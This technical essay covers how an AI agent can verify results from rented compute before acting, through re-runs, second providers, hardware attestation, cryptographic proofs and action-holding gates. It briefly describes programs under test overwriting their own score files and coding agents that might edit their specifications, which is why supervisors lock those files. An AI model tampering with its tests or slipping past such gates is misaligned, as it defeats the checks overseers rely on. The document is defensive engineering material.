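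Suppose a provider's record suggests that fewer than one in 1,000 of its results are false. If a false result would cost $100, the expected loss is at most 10 cents per job, and occasional checks are enough. If it would cost $50,000, the expected loss is up to $50, even if the provider is as honest on valuable jobs as on small ones. Re-running the 500 prompts in the example costs at most about $30, including the cost of the delay, so the agent should check the result despite the provider's record.

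No score can replace that check, because the provider's score is the same whether it ran the 500 prompts this time or made up the answers. But public records can help the agent choose whom to hire for the second run. If the same account first funded both providers, they may have the same owner, and the agent should pick a different pair.

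## Fitting a check between the result and the agent's action

An agent should check a result when the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of the check:

p × d × L > C.

Here p is the prior, the chance before any check that a false result will lead to the wrong action. d is the chance that the check catches such a result, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and C is the loss from running the check, including the loss from waiting.

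Suppose p is 1 percent in the model-switching example, and the agent re-runs 60 of the 500 answers. If 5 percent of the answers are false, d is 95 percent. The check avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.95 × $50,000 = $475 and costs about $6, so the agent should run it.

p includes only false results that change the agent's action. If a provider invents the scores but the new version would have passed anyway, the agent still makes the right decision, by luck, so that result is excluded. L is smaller when the agent can undo part of the damage. C should include the cost of false alarms. If 2 percent of honest results fail the check and each failure leads to a $52 re-run, false alarms add about $1 to the average cost.

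### The cost of each check in the example

At the speed Solberg published for Sable, proofs for the 500 prompts take about 12.8 GPU-hours and cost $32. Re-running the prompts without proofs takes 15 to 19 minutes, 1/41 to 1/50 of that time, and costs less than a dollar. The re-run uses Sable's integer model, so honest answers match exactly. Running the ordinary model in SGLang would take about nine minutes, but its answers might differ slightly.

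These timings come from texts with only 16 generated tokens. When Solberg ran 32 requests together on Qwen3-32B, the software generated 412 tokens per second. At that speed, re-running 500 answers of 512 tokens would take about ten minutes longer.

With attestation, the largest slowdown measured on Nvidia's B200 would add about six minutes, and hashing the weights would add two. The table compares the approaches when a single false answer decides the outcome. The last column gives the break-even prior, C / (d × L), above which a check is worth running.

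| Check | Extra rent | Added delay | Total cost | Chance of catching one decisive false answer | Break-even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | None | None | None | None | – |
| Re-run 60 answers on a trusted machine | 8 cents | 2 minutes | $6 | 12% | 0.1% |
| Second provider runs all 500 at the same time | Under $1 | None | Under $1 | 80% if a fifth of providers collude | 0.002% |
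| Re-run all 500 on a trusted machine | Under $1 | 15 to 19 minutes | $52 to $63 | Nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| Attestation | Under $1 | 8 minutes | $27 | Nearly 100%, unless the provider can forge a report | 0.05% |
| Sable proofs on 25 GPUs | $57 | 55 minutes | $240 | Nearly 100% | 0.5% |
| Sable proofs on one GPU | $32 | 12.8 hours | $2,600 | Nearly 100% | 5% |

A second provider adds the least delay because it works at the same time as the first, but the 80 percent falls to zero if the same dishonest owner runs both.

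To choose between two checks, the agent should compare the extra cost with the extra loss avoided. Re-running everything on a trusted machine costs about $51 more than using a second provider, and it catches the 20 percent of false results that the second provider misses. Catching those avoids an expected loss of $10,000 × p, so the trusted re-run is the better choice if p is above about 0.5 percent.

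For a job this small, though, the agent has little reason to hire a stranger. An established cloud company would charge only a few dollars for 19 minutes of GPU time, even at several times the stranger's price, so the saving is tiny compared with the $50,000 at stake.

The choice is harder for large jobs. Suppose a job took 10,000 GPU-hours and cost $25,000. A second run would cost another $25,000, re-running 12 percent of the work would cost $3,000, and proofs at Sable's ratio would cost over a million dollars. Attestation would add $500 to $1,250 if confidential mode slowed the job by 2 to 5 percent. If the prior probability of a bad result is 2 percent and acting on one could lose $50,000, a check would prevent an expected loss of at most $1,000, so only attestation could be worth its cost.

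### Setting the prior

The agent can estimate the rates of ordinary cheating and accidents by starting with those found in audits of working services and adjusting them using its own record with a provider.

Those rates are a poor guide to an attacker who saves the cheating for one valuable decision, so p tends to rise with L. The prior also depends on how the agent checks results. A provider that expects a full re-run has little reason to cheat, so a long series of checks that find nothing may mean that the checks are deterring cheating.

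With the break-even prior, the agent doesn't need an exact estimate of how likely an attack is. For the trusted re-run, it only has to decide whether more than about one in 1,000 jobs of this kind might attract an attack. If a competitor or a trader stands to gain thousands of dollars from a false pass, the agent can't safely assume that the chance is lower than that.

### When the agent should not act at all

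The rule above assumes the agent will act unless a check stops it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a decision model for agents that rely on stored memories, which also includes the option of doing nothing.

Suppose the prior is 5 percent and abandoning the switch would cost $1,000. Switching without a check has an expected loss of $2,500, so the agent should abandon the switch. Now add a check that gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time, whether the result is genuine or false. The result passes 86 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that it is false is about 0.6 percent, and the expected loss from switching is $291. If the agent switches only after a pass, its overall expected loss falls from $1,000 to $390, so the check is worth up to $610.

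If a false pass would cost $200,000 instead, the expected loss after the result passes the check would be $1,163. Abandoning the switch would cost $1,000, so the agent would still do better to abandon it and shouldn't pay for the check. It needs a more reliable check or a safer action. In this example, the 90 percent check stops being useful once the possible loss exceeds about $172,000.

### Secret weights and short deadlines

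If the weights are secret, the agent can't re-run the model, compare fingerprints or use Sable, whose proofs would leak the weights. FlashProve could handle 500 short multiple-choice questions in 21 batches, which would take about 78 minutes on one H100 and cost $2.60 in rent. For longer answers, attestation is more practical.

In either case, the agent should keep the commitment to the weights so that, when it later uses the model, it can ask for evidence based on the same commitment. Otherwise the owner could pass the evaluation with one model and serve another.

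An agent that must act within seconds can't wait 92.5 seconds for a Sable proof. It can instead attest a machine in advance and check only a signature on each answer, or ask two providers at once. Baser and colleagues propose TensorCommitments, a light check in which the provider commits to the model's internal values and reveals those from layers that the verifier picks. With LLaMA2, this added 0.97 percent to the provider's time and 0.12 percent for the verifier. The guarantee against a false output is only statistical, and the commitments don't prove where the values came from.

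The agent can re-run the job later to decide whether to keep using the provider, but this won't undo actions it has already taken. The agent should therefore limit how much it can lose on a single fast decision.

### Holding an action until the check passes

Even if the agent requests the right check, its language model may act before the check finishes. Several prototypes from 2026 use ordinary software, which the model can't bypass, to decide whether the agent can act yet.

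Atomix (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) is a layer between an agent and its tools that sorts actions by whether they can be undone. For example, an agent booking a trip might reserve a refundable flight and then send a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservation immediately but holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If a later step fails, Atomix cancels the flight and discards the email. In tests, it blocked all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones.

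Atomix can run a user-supplied test before it releases anything. A developer could use this to require a valid proof or two matching answers. But the protection depends on correct labels, because an email wrongly labeled as reversible goes out at once.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines a whole task before it releases messages or makes file changes permanent. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarize it, and post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks normal alone, but together they leak the password. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test, while adaptations of existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so its success rate on other kinds could be lower.

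*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) goes further and takes away the agent's power to carry out high-risk actions. The agent declares what it wants to do, and a separate hub gives the request a random identifier. The agent then collects signed statements from independent sources, for instance that the software passed its tests and that a security scan found no serious flaws. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another action. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed policy, and carries out the action or refuses.

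The hub can also require an attestation or a proof that an approved program produced a result. In the example, its policy might require a score of at least 475, evidence that the approved evaluation program produced that score, and a hash that matches the weights awaiting release. Salfeld-Nebgen warns that a compromised source can still authorize a bad action.

These gates themselves add very little delay. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), which describes a similar gate, the local checks took a median of 0.53 milliseconds. Nearly all the time goes into obtaining the evidence. The gate must also come before the action because, as *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) points out, a check on a tool's output can't undo an email or a transfer that the tool has already sent.

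Payment needs its own check. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* presents a prototype that pays a provider only after a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) has verified its proof. The agent receives the answer in under a second, while the proof takes 2 to 22 seconds. Settlement costs about 1.8 cents per request, and the method suits models with up to a few tens of millions of parameters. It protects the agent's money, but if the agent acts on the answer immediately, a failed proof comes too late to prevent that action.

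### What happens while the agent waits

The facts behind an action can change during a check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to release a data set after it passes validation. A routine update may change the version number without affecting the data set's approval, while a failed validation also changes the number but makes the release unsafe. A guard that looks only at the version number would block both. The agent should therefore recheck that the conditions for its action hold. In the example, it should confirm just before release that the weights still match the hash it tested.

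The right length for a challenge window depends on how long a dispute takes to prepare. For one type of dispute, *AGNT2* allows up to five minutes to fetch the data, one to find the error, one to build the evidence and five to submit it. That adds up to 12 minutes, so a one-hour window leaves a fivefold margin. In the example, re-running the answers would take another 15 to 19 minutes, which would raise the total to about 30 minutes and reduce the margin to twofold.

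Some windows are far longer. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) gives seven days as typical for machine-learning results that networks accept by default. At $200 per hour, a seven-day wait would cost $33,600. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that actions within such a network may go through quickly, but withdrawals to the main blockchain usually take days. An agent has to plan for that delay if it needs the money elsewhere.

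A challenge window can't protect against an irreversible action that the agent takes before the window closes, and waiting helps only if someone has a reason to check. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) calculates when a challenge is worth the risk to a watcher. If each side puts up $500 and an inspection costs $2, the watcher must be more than 50.2 percent sure that the claim is false. An agent on *EigenAI*'s network can instead request a "light audit", in which a few randomly chosen machines re-run the job at low cost.

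If money can fully repair the damage, the agent may not have to wait. The bonded-recourse design lets it continue during the window as long as its operator has set aside enough to pay every open claim. This could work for a wrongly canceled order but not for a leaked password.

### Chains of results

An agent often uses one result as the input for the next job. If a decision depends on ten results and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 9.6 percent. If the errors are random, checking nine of the results reduces this to 1 percent. But an attacker who knows which result the agent leaves unchecked could falsify that one, so checking the other nine may not help.

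*VET Your Agent* proves that if every component in such a chain has a sound proof system, the combined evidence is sound against any attacker that all the components can resist. For a chain that contains a cryptographic proof and an attestation, this guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can forge attestations. That attacker can falsify the attested step, and the proof will then show only that the next program processed the false data correctly.

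The evidence for each step must also refer to the same data. If one machine prepares a test set and another evaluates the model, both could supply valid evidence even though the second used a different test set. The agent should confirm that the output hash in the first record matches the input hash in the second. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, similarly requires the agent to have evidence from the right source about the right item before each important action. Later steps can use the actual results of earlier ones.

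Many organizations still lack such records. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison (2025) recalls from 17 years in the US government that companies sent health regulators their test reports as PDFs, sometimes containing screenshots. Morrison now works for EQTYLab, which sells software that links hashes of the data, code and results throughout an AI pipeline on trusted hardware. The company says this adds 10 percent to the computing required.

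*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers the chain with a single cryptographic proof. An agent's transcript contains its prompt, the model's text, and the replies from its tools. Like DeepProve, zkAgent proves a single pass over the finished text. It attaches a smaller proof for each tool reply, showing either that a particular web server sent the reply or that a stated program produced it.

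For GPT-2 and a transcript of 512 tokens, zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token to produce a proof, or about 205 seconds in total. That was 767 times as fast as zkGPT, and checking the proof took 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361 for zkGPT. For a coding assistant's run, the proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check. The model the agent wants to test in the example has about 260 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so these timings don't show that the method would be practical for it.

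### Evidence for inputs and tool replies

If the agent supplies a fixed test set, it can specify the set's hash and require the program to check the data against it. Live data is harder to verify because the agent doesn't know the right hash in advance. For example, if a rented machine fetches a share price for a simulation, the provider could change the price and then run the simulation correctly.

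An ordinary encrypted web connection doesn't help the agent detect an invented reply, because the provider and the web server share the keys that protect their messages, and the provider could use those keys to make one up. A Web Proof prevents this by adding a third party, called a notary. The provider and the notary run the provider's side of the connection together, and neither can complete it alone. The notary never sees the messages but signs a commitment to them. The provider can then show the agent the price and the notary's signature while hiding private details such as a password.

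In *VET Your Agent*'s tests, a first request to a hosted model took about 15 to 80 percent longer with a Web Proof. By the 32nd message, requests with a Web Proof took roughly two to eight times as long as direct ones, because each request repeated the whole conversation. Summarizing older messages would reduce the added time.

A proxy inside trusted hardware is faster than Web Proofs. It forwards messages and attests to what it received, which adds at most about 20 percent to the time, but it can read everything it forwards. VeriTrade, a trading agent built for the same study, used such a proxy for public market data. Each decision took 4.2 seconds when VeriTrade also used a proxy for its language model, and 5.8 seconds when it used Web Proofs for the model instead. Its developers chose Web Proofs to keep the prompts private.

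A Web Proof shows what a server sent, but not which model produced it. A dishonest notary could also help forge a proof. VeriTrade's method doesn't guarantee freshness, so a provider could present yesterday's price with a valid proof. The agent should ask for a timestamp, or include a new random number in the request if the server will repeat it in the reply.

*TessPay* (2026) proposes similar evidence for the instruction an agent received, its call to a language model, and its call to a tool, and releases payment only after checking all of them. The record may still omit an input. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a program that reads a hidden value it never declared, which a check of the declared inputs can't detect. The agent should therefore run important programs without network access and with only the files they need.

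### Where to run the check

A provider that controls the checking program can replace it with one that always accepts, so the agent should run the check on its own computer or on a machine that doesn't belong to the provider. If the agent runs on rented hardware, the software that authorizes its actions should run elsewhere. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the same point about an agent's activity logs, which come from the system whose integrity is in doubt. It proposes adding an independent hardware report, although its small experiment used an emulated security chip.

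Ordinary software should check whether a proof is valid, because it can do so more reliably than the agent's language model, but someone still has to choose the right statement to prove. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) tested an agent that ran a series of connected proofs for statistical analyses. If the model chose the wrong type of proof, the system could produce a valid proof of the wrong statistical test. With tools that checked and corrected the model's choices, the agent completed 93 percent of its tasks using Qwen-3 32B.

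The program in the statement can also be wrong. *[Draft/Idea] Confidential Agent Policy Verdicts* (2026), a proposed standard for proving that an action follows a policy, gives the example of a program that ignores the policy and always answers "allow". Its proofs would pass just like those of a correct program. The developer of the payment prototype made a related mistake and, for a time, ran a verifier built from an older key than the published one. A proof can't reveal such mismatches by itself, so the agent should compare the hashes of the program, the model and the verification key with values from an independent source.

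### Programs that change their own test results

Evaluations have another weakness that none of these checks can detect. Suppose the agent rents an honest machine to test a piece of code, and the code overwrites the file that records its score. The machine has still run the specified program on the specified inputs, so an attestation or a proof would confirm the false score, and a second provider would get the same one.

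The agent has to keep the scoring program out of reach of the program under test. In the model-switching example, it can ask for the 500 raw answers and score them itself. For a software test, it can run the code in one isolated environment and judge the output in another.

Developers of AI agents that write code already take similar precautions. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), the supervising software saves a copy of the specification before the agent starts and keeps it where the agent can't edit it. It then rejects the work if the specification or the tools differ from their original versions. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) has a separate agent rebuild the software from a clean state and repeat every test, instead of accepting the first agent's evidence about its own work.

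### Choosing a combination

*Toward Web 4.0* recommends cryptographic guarantees for high-stakes autonomous actions and accepts reputation or deposits when the risk is lower. Given the costs described above, the choice of check also depends on the agent's deadline and the size of the job.

Combining two checks helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a provider has a 10 percent chance of forging an attestation, and a second provider has a 20 percent chance of returning the same false answer. If these events are independent, both checks fail 2 percent of the time.

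| Situation | Suitable combination |
|---|---|
| Small loss, and the agent can undo the action | Choose a provider by reputation and re-run occasional jobs |
| Many results, and only widespread errors matter | Have the provider commit to all the answers, then re-run about 60 on a trusted machine |
| One answer could decide a costly action | Compare all answers from two providers with different owners, or re-run everything on a trusted machine |
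| Nobody can re-run the job exactly | Use attested hardware in a known data center and hash the inputs and outputs |
| Secret weights | Use attestation tied to a commitment to the weights, or FlashProve for short greedy answers |
| The agent must act within seconds | Attest the machine in advance, query two providers, and limit the size of the action |
| The provider fetches live data | Combine a Web Proof or attested proxy with evidence for the computation |
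| The program under test could alter its score | Score its output in a separate environment, then check that the scored output is genuine |
| The action is permanent and a strong check is available | Hold the action until a proof or full re-run passes |
| The action is permanent and no available check is strong enough | Delay, take a smaller reversible step, or ask a person |

The agent can reduce L by taking a smaller step first. In the example, it could start by switching 1 percent of customers to the new version. If the loss is proportional to the number of customers, a false pass would then cost about $500. At a 1 percent prior, the expected loss without a check would be about $5, which is less than the $6 spot-check. The trial also shows how the new version performs on real requests, which no check of the provider's computation can do. A smaller step doesn't help if a single bad answer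 could cause the whole loss.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires human approval for every irreversible action unless someone has already verified the instructions the agent is following. Along with the scores, the agent should report which checks it ran, which answers differed between providers, and the consequences of a wrong decision, so that the person can order another check or decide that the action isn't worth the risk.
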